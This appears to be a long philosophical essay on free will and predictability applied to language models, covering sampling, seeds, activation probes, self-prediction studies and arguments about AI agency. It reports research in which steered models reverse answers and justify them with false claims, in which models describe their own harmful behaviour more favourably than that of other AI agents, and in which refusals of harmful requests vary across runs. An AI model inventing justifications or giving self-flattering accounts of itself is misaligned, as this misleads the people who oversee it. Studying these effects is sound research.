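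The new study analysed answers from 1,296 people in the United States, each of whom read one of twelve versions of a story. In some versions Jeremy robbed a bank, in others he saved a child, and the rest described no particular act. Participants estimated the chance that he would do something other than what he had to do in the story. Half of those who read about a particular act gave a figure above zero, as did 64 per cent of those who read the abstract versions. These answers conflict with the story, since a forecast that follows from the past and the laws of nature cannot fail. People who gave them tended to attribute more free will. So the 76 per cent in the earlier study cannot all be counted as believing that a determined choice can be free.

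In half of the versions, a robot took Jeremy's place. It robbed the same bank or saved the same child, and it was just as predictable, but people credited it with much less free will and responsibility. In the stories about a particular act, whether the agent was a human or a robot accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in free-will ratings that the study's other factors did not explain. Whether the story used the supercomputer or the restarting universe accounted for about 8 per cent, and whether the act was good or bad made no overall difference.

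People also thought the human was more likely than the robot to depart from the forecast. In the statistical analysis, their judgments about free will explained this difference, but their estimates of how likely each was to depart from the forecast didn't explain why their free will judgments differed. Nadelhoffer and colleagues conclude that people start by regarding a human as free and then interpret the story to fit that belief. Everyone answered the questions in a single sitting, so the analysis can't establish which thought came first. But if people had been judging by predictability, the human and the robot should have received similar ratings. They seem to have judged largely by habit, based on what kind of thing was choosing.

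Every robot in the study was perfectly predictable, so the study does not test whether a less predictable robot would get more credit. The stories did not describe how the robot worked, so participants had to rely on what they already believed about robots. People also seem to doubt that existing AI systems have free will. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) cites 2024 work by Astobiza on public opinion about this question and summarises the answer as broadly negative, though List himself is more open to the idea.

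### Why a majority cannot settle the matter

Nadelhoffer and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe about a universe in which everything is determined. When one group was asked whether anyone there could be fully responsible for their actions, 84 per cent said no. A second group read about Bill, an inhabitant of that universe who murders his wife and children to be with his secretary, and 72 per cent said he was fully responsible. The two majority answers can't both be true, because if nobody there can be fully responsible, then Bill isn't. Most people in one of the groups were therefore wrong, but we can't tell which group from the percentages.

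The gap between people's ratings of Jeremy and the robot raises the same difficulty. People are right to treat the two differently if Jeremy weighs his reasons and the robot replays a fixed sequence of movements, but the difference looks like prejudice if the robot weighs reasons much as he does. Researchers could measure the gap more precisely with more participants, but they would have to examine how the robot produces its choices to find out whether the gap is justified.

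## Predicting a language model from its internal state

The people who rated Jeremy and the robot had to guess how the robot worked. With a language model, anyone who has the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can follow each step from a request to a reply, record every intermediate result and run the process again. Neuroscientists can't do any of this with a brain. Language models are therefore useful for studying how much of an answer an internal state settles in advance, and where chance comes in.

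### From scores to a token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It represents the text so far as lists of numbers, and each of its layers updates them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain how the final list leads to a token. The model compares it with a learned list for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, and so gives each token a score. Scores can be negative and needn't add up to anything in particular. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

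```
p_i = exp(z_i / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + exp(z_2 / T) + ... + exp(z_K / T)]
```

Here *z_i* is the score of token *i*, *K* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and exp(*x*) is the number *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. *T* is the temperature, which the operator sets. Raising it shrinks the differences between scores and makes the probabilities more equal, while lowering it concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens.

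Suppose a model has only two possible replies to a request, and it gives "comply" a score of 4 and "refuse" a score of 1. At temperature 1, their weights are exp(4) ≈ 54.60 and exp(1) ≈ 2.72, so the chance of "comply" is 54.60 / (54.60 + 2.72) ≈ 0.95.

| Temperature | Weight of "comply" | Weight of "refuse" | Chance of "comply" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 7.39 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| **1** | 54.60 | 2.72 | 0.95 |
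| **0.5** | 2,980.96 | 7.39 | 0.998 |
| **0** | Undefined | Undefined | 1, by convention |

Only the gap between the scores matters, so 104 and 101 would give the same chances. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software skips it and takes the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding.

At higher temperatures, the software usually samples a token by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and checking which token's interval contains it. At temperature 1, "comply" covers the interval from 0 to about 0.953 and "refuse" covers the rest, so a draw of 0.90 gives "comply". At temperature 2, the boundary moves to about 0.818, and the same draw gives "refuse". The software then adds the token to the text, and the model computes scores for the next one.

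Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. In top-p sampling, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen total. If that total is 0.9, "comply" reaches it alone at temperature 1, so "refuse" can no longer be drawn, even though the scores haven't changed. This is rather like blocking one of Jones's neural pathways.

### What the seed settles

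The software normally draws this number from a pseudo-random generator, which follows fixed rules from a starting value called the seed. The same seed always gives the same series of draws. Whether the choice between "comply" and "refuse" is open therefore depends on whether we hold the seed fixed.

| What we hold fixed | What can still vary |
|---|---|
| **Weights and prompt** | The temperature, and so both the probabilities and the token |
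| **Also the temperature, at 1** | The token, with a 0.95 chance of "comply" |
| **Also the seed and the number of draws so far** | The token, but only through small numerical differences between runs |
| **Also the exact conditions of the computation** | Nothing, unless the hardware fails |

Hydari and Iqbal prove the last row by considering two copies of a model that start with the same text and the same generator state. Both copies compute the same probabilities and make the same random draw, so they produce the same token. Their texts then still match and their generators have advanced equally, so the next token is the same too, and so on to the end of the reply. In their script, two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, a small early language model, each sample 40 tokens at temperature 0.8 and should write the same text.

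Libertarians ask whether another choice was possible with the whole past held fixed, and the state of the random number generator is part of that past. So when an ordinary sampler produces "comply", an earlier condition was sufficient for it, as in the version of Jones's vote where a hidden headache settled the outcome. Without the seed, the best anyone can do is predict "comply" every time, which is right about 95 per cent of the time, but someone who knows the seed can predict each refusal as well.

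Engineers could replace the generator with a device that counts radioactive decays. On the usual understanding of quantum physics, the token would then be undetermined until the device produced its number. But the probabilities would stay the same, and nobody could tell from the replies which kind of generator the system used. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that neither kind of draw amounts to choosing.

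### Small differences between runs

A model can give different outputs for the same prompt even when the temperature is set to 0 or the seed is fixed. Computers round their results as they go, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. An online service processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, who argue that changing batch sizes are the main reason nearly all such services give varying outputs. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change in their scores can reverse their ranking, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ.

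LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that keeps the order of the additions constant. When each test was run 50 times on the model Qwen3-8B, the normal mode produced between 1 and 18 different outputs per test, while the deterministic mode always produced exactly one. The deterministic mode slowed the system down by about a third on average. It also lets users set a seed for each request, so that a sampled reply is the same every time.

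*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds, from measurements on several models and kinds of chip, that this numerical noise matters for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and is negligible near 0 or 1. It would therefore make little difference to "comply" at a probability of 0.95. The noise also doesn't supply the indeterminism that libertarians want, since other people's requests are part of the past, just as the seed is.

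### How stable the choices are

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how consistently models comply or refuse. He gave 876 harmful requests to four fairly small models and ran each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model then classified every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. For between 18 and 28 per cent of requests, depending on the model, the 20 replies did not all receive the same classification.

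At temperature 1, between 12.6 and 23.6 per cent of requests changed classification across the five seeds. At temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference, between 4.9 and 12 per cent still did. Larsen attributes these changes partly to numerical noise and partly to the judging model, which sometimes classified replies inconsistently.

Such figures can make a model seem less predictable than it is. In the worked example at temperature 1, the probability of "comply" is 0.9526. The chance that all five runs give "comply" is 0.9526^5 ≈ 0.78, so about 22 per cent of requests with these odds would show at least one change. A forecaster who always predicted "comply" would still be right 95 per cent of the time.

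The instability was also concentrated in certain topics. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies fell into the most common category. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89.3 per cent were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. The groups are rough because he sorted the requests by keyword, but a forecaster could use the topic to judge how far to trust a prediction.

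### Reading an answer before the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The chance of an answer then depends on all the reasoning that the model might write:

```
P(answer) = sum over every possible reasoning r of P(r) × P(answer | r)
```

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of just 20 tokens. Researchers can estimate the answer's probability by running the model many times, or look for a sign of the answer in the model's internal activity, much as Soon's group did with the brain.

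In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for such a sign in five models. They recorded the activity at the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Let's think step by step", before the model had written any reasoning. They used 500 training questions to compute the average activity that preceded a final "yes" and the average that preceded a final "no". The difference between these averages gave them a probe, a simple formula that scores new activity by how closely it points towards "yes". They tested the probe on 500 other questions. The models sampled their replies at temperature 0.7.

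The researchers measured success by AUC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly picked case that ends in "yes" higher than a randomly picked case that ends in "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Question put to the model | AUC across the five models |
|---|---|
| **Does this statement about history contain an anachronism?** | 0.988 to 1.000 |
| **Is this social behaviour acceptable?** | 0.993 to 0.998 |
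| **Is this statement about sport plausible?** | 0.808 to 0.961 |
| **Does this conclusion follow from the premises?** | 0.688 to 0.878 |

The smallest Gemma model got only 77.2 per cent of the anachronism questions right, but the AUC for predicting its answers was 0.997, so the probe must have picked up its mistakes as well as its correct answers. Prediction was weakest on logic, where reasoning generally helped the models most, raising the larger Gemma model's accuracy from 65.4 to 89.6 per cent. Cox and colleagues conclude that on these questions the models work out the answer while they reason, which leaves less for a probe to find beforehand.

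Early activity can predict the answer with an AUC near 1 without being sufficient for it. In a separate test, the researchers took questions that the models had answered correctly and replaced the reasoning with a version that contained a mistake. On the anachronism questions, every model changed its answer more than half the time. The early activity predicts these answers so well because the reasoning that the models normally write agrees with it. Like the football game that sends Ted to the fridge, the early activity leads to the answer provided that nothing else intervenes.

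But the early activity does seem to influence the answer. When the researchers pushed a model's activity along the probe's direction while it was writing, the model often gave the opposite answer, and it did so more often than after an equally large push in an unrelated direction. Some models also made false statements that supported the new answer. For example, after a push towards "yes" on a question about sport, one wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

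In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found something similar when models decide whether to use a tool, an outside program that carries out some task. They tested two models on two sets of requests. Before the first token of reasoning, their probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.90 in all four combinations and above 0.95 in three. Predictions became less accurate early in the reasoning and were almost perfect by the end. The early prediction agreed with the final one more than 80 per cent of the time. Where they disagreed, the reasoning may have changed the decision, or the early probe may have been wrong.

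Esakkiraja and colleagues also pushed the models towards or away from using a tool. Their strongest pushes reversed between 11 and 79 per cent of decisions when the models reasoned first, while pushes in an unrelated direction reversed none. One request was to play a children's song, but the only tool available set the volume. Without a push, the model explained that it couldn't play the song, but after the push it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. They report that the models often justified a reversed decision in their written reasoning instead of resisting it.

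Probes predict these answers far better than brain scans predicted button presses. But the probes had an advantage, because most of the questions the models were asked had a correct answer, and researchers can read every number inside a model exactly.

A probe's success also doesn't establish how much the prediction depends on access to the model's internal state. Before the model writes anything, its weights and the prompt fully determine that state, so an outsider might learn to predict the same answers from the prompt alone. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows that this is a real possibility by re-examining experiments in which models had to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own internal activity. Simple classifiers that used only the initial representation of the input did as well as the models.

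### Where chance enters

Dennett placed chance in the considerations that occur to a person before her final judgment, and saw no use for it after that judgment. Chance can enter at either point in a language model. Suppose two models, A and B, each comply with a request about 70 per cent of the time. Model A samples its reasoning, which favours complying in 70 per cent of runs, and then follows that reasoning 99 times in 100. Model B always writes the same reasoning and then samples its answer, with a 70 per cent chance of complying.

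| | Forecast before the reasoning | Forecast after reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | Right about 70% of the time | Right 99% of the time |
| **Model B** | Right 70% of the time | Right 70% of the time |

Model A is like Dennett's doctoral student choosing between two jobs, in that its answers vary but each one fits the reasoning before it. Model B is like someone who thinks carefully and then tosses a weighted coin. Studying its reasoning would not explain why it complied on one run and refused on another.

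The tool experiments suggest that real models can be like model A, since the decision was almost perfectly predictable by the end of the reasoning. The logic questions also suggest this, because probes found only a weak sign of the answer beforehand. On the anachronism questions, the answer was so predictable at the start that sampling probably affected little more than the wording. This case is closer to Dennett's answer box, where chance decided between finger and foot while the answer stayed the same. A model that gives a one-token answer without reasoning, at a temperature above 0, is like model B.

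This parallel is an interpretation of the experiments, which tested how well researchers could predict answers, not whether models deliberate as people do. The parallel also concerns only where variation enters. The draws still come from a pseudo-random generator, so model A's answer has a sufficient cause in its past. Dennett's model allows this.

### Models as forecasters of themselves

Ruth might predict her own behaviour better than her friend can. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues reported something similar for language models. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first from records of its behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did. They took this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence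 lacks.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran a broader test with more controls. They measured nine kinds of behaviour in twelve versions of nine models, including recent ones such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. For example, they recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each school or university subject when a user pushed back. They then correlated these rates with forecasts from several sources. A correlation of 1 would mean the forecasts rose and fell exactly in line with the behaviour, and 0 would mean they were no help.

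| Source of the forecast | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| **The model, given only a description of the situation** | 0.04 |
| **The model, shown the exact test questions** | 0.24 |
| **The model, shown the questions but asked about AI agents in general** | 0.28 |
| **Other models' forecasts of their own behaviour, averaged** | 0.35 |
| **Other models' actual behaviour, averaged** | 0.53 |

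A model's forecasts matched its own behaviour only slightly better than they matched other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25), and the largest models were not detectably better at this than the smaller ones. The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was that they gave lower rates of harmful behaviour than they gave for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models describe how AI assistants usually behave, with a bias in their own favour.

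That can be consistent with the probe experiments, which found clear signs of an answer inside the model, because the forecasts were about different things. A probe predicts one answer to one prompt that the model is already processing. A rate of giving in to pushback exists only across many prompts, so it may not be present in any single run of the model, as Blandfort and Pawar suggest.

Models do better at predicting narrow features of their own behavior. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to begin its replies with particular words. The model could then answer questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", although its training had included no such questions. This shows that the model can predict its own first word, but not that it can do so better than an outsider who knows what it was trained to do.

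Studies disagree on whether a model has an advantage over other models in predicting or explaining its own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and, separately, each other's. Each model's answers were predicted as well by the other model as by the model itself. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help others predict its behaviour more than another model's explanations do, even when the other model is stronger. Some of this advantage may come from written reasoning that only the model itself could see, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning.

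Even if a model has a real advantage in predicting itself, that advantage need not come from self-observation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the objection that models are better at predicting whatever resembles them, and a model resembles itself most. At temperature 0 and under the same numerical conditions, an exact copy could predict the original perfectly by processing the same prompt, without observing the original. Singh and colleagues likewise note that the model in Binder's study may have been simulating its own response, which doesn't require it to represent its internal states.

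Training a model to predict itself can also change the behaviour it is supposed to predict, much as showing Ruth a forecast might change her mind. Blandfort and Pawar found that the models they trained partly described their behaviour from before the training. *Introspective Coupling* (2026), however, reports that a model's explanations matched its changed behaviour better than the fixed explanations in its training data did.

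A recent survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. Even if models have such access, it would give them an advantage only over observers who have to work from their inputs and outputs. Someone with a copy of the weights, the seed and control over the computation doesn't need the model's account of itself, because she can run the copy first and see what it does.

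## Whether a predictable learned system is an agent

Anyone who can run a copy of a language model under the same conditions can predict everything it will write. If predictability ruled out agency, no such model could be an agent. Most philosophers who write about artificial agency deny that it does, but they disagree about whether predictability counts in favour of agency or is irrelevant to it.

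Suppose Ruth retires and her charity gives her job to a language model that can read the accounts and make payments. A donor has paid the same pledge twice, and the model can refund the second payment or leave it in the charity's account. With greedy decoding under fixed computing conditions, it refunds the money every time. With sampling at temperature 1, the same weights produce a refund in 98 of 100 runs. With an account of agency, we should be able to decide whether the greedy and sampled versions differ in any way that matters.

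### Predicting by beliefs and desires

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, a forecaster uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, she assumes it will work as its makers intended, as people do when they trust an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, she works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expects it to act rationally on those beliefs and desires. For example, she expects a refund because the bookkeeping model has seen both payments and has instructions to keep the accounts correct.

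Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and "voluminously" is an intentional system, and that being such a system is all there is to having beliefs. He sounds more cautious in an earlier passage, quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), where he writes that some computers "undeniably" are intentional systems, whether or not any computer can have thoughts or desires.

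Dennett argues that the definition does not cover every predictable object. We can predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, but this tells us nothing we didn't already know, since we chose the belief and the desire to fit. The forecast about the refund does tell us something new, because nobody could have worked it out by hand from billions of weights.

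That answer seems to make agency depend on the forecaster's limitations. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians whose physics is good enough to predict human behaviour particle by particle. They could predict us without the intentional stance, just as an engineer can predict a thermostat without it, which raises the question of whether we are believers from their point of view.

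Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have placed the same order and had about the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see what those movements have in common, they don't understand something about the world, however accurate their forecasts are.

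He also imagines a prediction contest between the Martian and a human. They listen as a woman answers the telephone and learns that someone is coming home within the hour, with the boss, and will pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside with two people in it, and that one of them will be carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction only after calculating every near-collision on the road, so the human's success looks like magic to the Martian.

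Someone who predicts the bookkeeping model by running a copy resembles the Martian, except that she needn't understand any of the steps. She gets the exact wording of the letter to the donor, but may not notice that thousands of other letters would also have returned the money. Sampling varies the wording, but the intentional stance was never meant to predict wording. Dennett notes that in chess it usually narrows the legal moves to perhaps half a dozen plausible ones.

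So on his view, the greedy and sampled versions have the same status as agents, provided that sampling preserves the pattern. Randomness adds nothing to a model's agency, but too much of it can destroy that agency, because at a high enough temperature the model writes gibberish that we could not predict from any set of beliefs and desires.

Links to the world contribute much more. Dennett is willing to credit a thermostat with about half a dozen beliefs, but they are hardly about heat, since the same device could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. If we gave it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it would suit fewer other jobs, and its internal states would be more definitely about the temperature of the room it heats. By the same reasoning, a model that checks bank records and detects failed refunds has a better claim to beliefs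 about the charity's money than one that only writes about it.

A good forecasting record doesn't explain why the method works. The model may refund duplicate payments because it represents what the charity owes, or because certain phrases usually precede refunds in its training data. Forecasts based on the two explanations could agree until an unusual case arose. *Interrogating artificial agency*, which discusses ChatGPT, concludes that judgments about a system's agency must consider its architecture as well as its behaviour.

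### List's three conditions

List adopts Dennett's method but treats its success as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. He compares this to his driving licence, which is evidence that he can drive but isn't what his ability consists in. His question is whether an AI system can have free will, and he sets three conditions:

1. **Intentional agency.** The system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
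2. **Alternative possibilities.** It has different courses of action that it could take.
3. **Causal control.** Its intentional states are the difference-making causes of what it does.

For List, a belief is a representation of how things are, and a desire is a representation of a state to be achieved or a ranking of such states. Critics object that language models merely produce statistically suitable text and often contradict themselves. List answers with an argument by Levinstein and Herrmann that something like beliefs may help a system predict tokens, so training could produce them as a by-product. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual neurons in language models that reliably encode places and times. Whether a particular model has beliefs is then largely an empirical question.

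List thinks the second condition follows from the way we explain what agents do. When we explain a vote or a purchase by someone's goals, we assume she had several options, assessed them and chose one. We also usually want to know why a self-driving car drove on *rather than* stopping. If we need this kind of explanation for a system, we have reason to attribute alternatives to it.

List therefore disagrees with Frankfurt, and with some of Dennett's writings, about whether freedom requires alternatives. Dennett used the example of Martin Luther, who, when asked to renounce his criticism of the Church, reportedly said he could do no other. Dennett took this to be a free choice without an alternative. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values.

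For the third condition, List uses the example of raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. His intention is a difference-making cause if two counterfactuals are true:

- If he had not had the intention, he would not have raised his arm.
- If he had had the intention in other, similar circumstances, he would also have raised his arm.

The exact state of his neurons is too detailed to pass this test. If a few neurons had fired differently, he would probably still have had the intention and raised his arm, so the first counterfactual is false of that exact state. For an AI system, the question is whether its actions vary systematically with its goals and representations. The experiments in which researchers reversed a model's answer by pushing its internal activity in one direction are some evidence that they do.

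### Possibility at two levels

Because List requires alternatives, he has to explain how a system running on deterministic algorithms could have any. He answers that what is possible depends on how finely we describe the system. Suppose the bookkeeping model could be in any of three exact internal states when it finds the duplicate payment.

| Exact state | Description in terms of beliefs and goals | Outcome |
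|---|---|---|
| **1** | Believes the donor paid twice, wants correct accounts | Refund |
| **2** | Believes the donor paid twice, wants correct accounts | Refund |
| **3** | Believes the donor paid twice, wants correct accounts | Letter asking the donor what happened |

Each exact state allows only one outcome, but the description in the middle column fits all three states. Given only that description, the model may either send a refund or write to the donor. The system is therefore deterministic as a computation but indeterministic as an agent, and List thinks the agent's level is the one that matters for free will.

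This won't satisfy a libertarian, who wants to know whether another outcome was possible with everything held fixed, and in each row of the table it wasn't. A coarse description can also leave outcomes open for things that don't make choices. For example, "a scratch card from this shop" leaves open whether the card wins or loses.

List's main safeguard is to require that explaining a system as a chooser be clearly better than explaining it in other ways. He therefore excludes thermostats and chess computers. A fixed rule that assigns a next position to every position explains a chess program's play as well as saying that the program chooses the best move. He thinks we may treat a system as a chooser when it is too complex to explain by such a rule in practice.

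But whether an explanation is feasible depends on who is explaining, and Nozick's Martians could manage without the intentional one. So List needs something like Dennett's reply, that the intentional explanation is better because it identifies what all the refunds have in common, and not just because people can't follow the computation.

List denies that free will requires unpredictability. He dislikes alcohol, so his friends can predict that he will order a soft drink, but the choice is still his. They can predict it because he chooses for reasons they understand, just as Ruth's friend could.

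Under List's conditions, being deterministic or predictable doesn't count against the greedy version. Sampling may count slightly against a system, because the counterfactual about similar circumstances requires the same intention to lead to the same act. If the sampled version writes in its reasoning that the second payment might be a gift, and so decides to ask the donor, its act still follows its intention. But if it has decided on a refund and sampling happens to produce the token for "keep", its intention has failed to control its act.

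Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher, goes further than List and argues that some systems already meet the three conditions. The abstract of his 2025 paper, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, discusses Voyager, which combines a language model with other components to play Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictitious assassin drone. Martela argues that the only viable way to explain either is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. ZME Science explains that, under his second condition, a system can have alternatives without escaping causality if it has mechanisms such as deliberation and foresight.

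He calls this functional free will and distinguishes it from physical free will, in which intentions would alter physical chains of causes. List thinks free will exists only at the level of agents, so he avoids the distinction because it makes functional free will sound like a lesser kind.

Martela argues that if we can predict a system's behaviour by treating it as making choices, that is a reason to attribute free will to it. He says we need to assume that Voyager, an AI agent that plays Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional drone, have free will if we want to predict their behaviour. Voyager is the more useful example because people can observe it and test rival explanations. Spitenik's behaviour can't test the claim, because its author decides what goals it has.

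### Keshet's argument

Keshet argues that none of this is enough for moral responsibility. His argument concerns transformers, the design behind most language models:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. An agent can do this only if it has intrinsic intentionality and can attribute its actions to itself.
3. An agent of this kind has the free will that responsibility calls for.
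4. Transformers have neither intrinsic intentionality nor self-attributed action, so they don't have this free will.
5. So it is a mistake to hold them morally responsible.

Keshet supports the first premise by contrasting a person who deliberately deceives someone with a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Only the deception expresses a commitment that the person can be asked to answer for.

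The second premise assumes that a state can be about something. A person's thought that there is a dog in the yard has a meaning for her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a faulty thermometer isn't mistaken. Keshet calls the thought's meaning intrinsic and the reading's derived. Self-attributed action means taking an act as one's own, as when someone recognises that she has broken a promise. The third premise doesn't require indeterminism, because Keshet understands free will as acting for reasons and owning what one does.

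The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Keshet points out that training rewards a model for predicting the next token, whether or not the text is true. He adds John Searle's argument that manipulating symbols by rules isn't understanding them, and Stevan Harnad's argument that symbols defined only by other symbols have no meaning of their own. He thinks models that also process images or sound still rely too heavily on text to escape the problem.

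Keshet argues that sampling doesn't amount to choosing, because "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". He is right, and Dennett and List have no reason to disagree. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* (2018) even includes in its definition of agency that an agent's will comes from a non-random process inside it. Keshet reaches the same verdict on greedy decoding, so both versions of the bookkeeping model fail, regardless of how predictable they are.

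According to the philosopher Ruth Chang, a person whose reasons are evenly matched can will one consideration to be her reason for choosing. *Artificial Intelligence and Agency* treats this ability as a hallmark of agency, and argues that AI systems lack it because they break ties by logic, mathematics, arbitrary rules or randomness. If "refund" and "ask" had exactly equal scores, greedy decoding would need an arbitrary rule and sampling would make a random draw, and neither would be willing a reason. But a shopper who takes one of several hundred identical soup cans is still acting, though she needn't will a reason for her choice, so the hallmark seems too strict as a general requirement for agency.

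The fourth premise is less secure than the point about sampling. Levinstein and Herrmann's argument shows that we can't infer what a trained model contains from what its training rewarded. Keshet also says that sampling plays no part in training. That is true of next-token prediction on existing text, but developers usually train chat models further by reinforcement learning, in which the model samples replies and its weights change according to how those replies score. Next-token prediction is therefore only part of how these models came to behave as they do, though this doesn't show that they have intrinsic intentionality.

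In an appendix answering four objections, Keshet replies to defenders of the intentional stance that predicting a system as if it had beliefs doesn't make those beliefs meaningful *for the system*. Dennett denies that there is any further fact about what is meaningful for the system, so this reply restates their disagreement. Functionalists hold that a state is mental because of its causal role. Keshet replies that matching inputs and outputs don't guarantee meaning. But most functionalists also care about the causal roles of internal states, and a system could match a person's outputs without matching those roles.

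He replies to compatibilists that models follow statistical correlations and don't respond to reasons. The contrast is doubtful, because a correlation learned in training may be what makes a model's output depend on reasons. Finally, he says a model can argue eloquently about ethics without taking a stance. It may say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and defend breaking them in another, without any capacity to reconcile the two positions.

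People can check these last two claims by showing a model both of its statements about promises and seeing whether it revises one for a good reason. If Keshet would dismiss even consistently good revisions as simulation, then behaviour is irrelevant, and he needs another way to tell intrinsic from derived meaning.

Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that language models aren't morally responsible, not that they aren't agents. A cat acts on goals, even though it makes no promises and can't answer for what it does.

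### Agency as a matter of degree

Whether a model is an agent may not have a yes-or-no answer. In 2024 Symons and Abumusab proposed studying agency as a matter of dimensions and degrees, because a single threshold hides how language models are already affecting social life. *The Embodied Hijack* illustrates how a model might score differently on different dimensions. It says current conversational models can start causal chains and solve problems in pursuit of goals, but do not maintain themselves as organisms do. It describes moral agency, which it associates with responsiveness to reasons, as absent "in core sense".

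Many models act only when prompted, and some philosophers conclude from this lack of initiative that these models act only as partners of the people who direct them. List compares such a system to a hibernating animal whose agency is temporarily dormant. He accepts that systems can have more or less initiative and that judgments about free will may come in degrees.

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, want to keep a threshold. They think there is a categorical difference between a system with some agent-like qualities and an agent, because we rely on machines but trust agents. On their account, agents are systems that things can be "up to". It may be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. What an agent does always depends on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, on its repertoire of possible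 actions and on its environment, and its actions change these in turn.

They judged that the language models of 2024 fell short, but thought a system combining a suitable agent architecture with modules for carrying out tasks might qualify. Martela describes systems that add memory, planning and execution units to a language model, so a judgment about the model alone may not apply to them.

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also say that we can anticipate what an agent is likely to do without fully predicting it. That describes what a cat's owner knows, and the cat wouldn't lose its agency if someone else could predict every move. Sampling does have one effect that bears on their account, since copies with different seeds can build up different histories. But two greedy copies working for different charities would do so as well.

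The practical argument for a threshold isn't compelling, because trust also comes in degrees. The charity could let the model refund £20 on its own but require a person's approval for £2,000. It would base these limits on how well the model handles particular tasks, and would learn little more by deciding whether the model is an agent.

### Changing the reasons

In their 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza offer a more direct way to examine how a system decides. They accept that Black leaves Jones with no alternative, but point out that Jones's own deliberation produces his vote. Jones has what they call guidance control if that deliberation is his own and would have responded suitably to different reasons had Black been absent.

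The test compares the actual case with hypothetical ones and does not require any of them to involve chance, so it works with greedy decoding as well as with sampling. Researchers can run the hypothetical cases on a language model by changing the prompt and keeping the weights the same.

*Against Coercion* (2026) applies the idea to AI and considers weak responsiveness sufficient, which means the system must recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise, and act on it, in at least one hypothetical case. The paper concludes that current language models arguably show some responsiveness to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza themselves set a higher standard, requiring an agent to recognise reasons in a regular and intelligible pattern, including some moral reasons, because otherwise someone who responded to a single bizarre reason would pass.

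In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) gave language models moral dilemmas at temperature 0, so that chance would not affect the answers, and then added personal relationships or social pressure. The models adjusted their judgments, which Porter takes as evidence of a limited, compatibilist form of free will. Porter would have counted the hypothesis as false if the answers had never changed.

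But a changed answer isn't enough, because social pressure is often a bad reason to revise a moral judgment. A model that changes its answer under such pressure may just be matching the view of whoever spoke last. A better test would include both changes that should alter the decision and changes that shouldn't.

| Change to the bookkeeping case | Should the model still refund the money? |
|---|---|
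| **The donor writes that the second payment was a gift** | No |
| **The bank reports that the second payment never arrived** | No |
| **The donor has a different name** | Yes |
| **A colleague says "just keep it" and gives no reason** | Yes |

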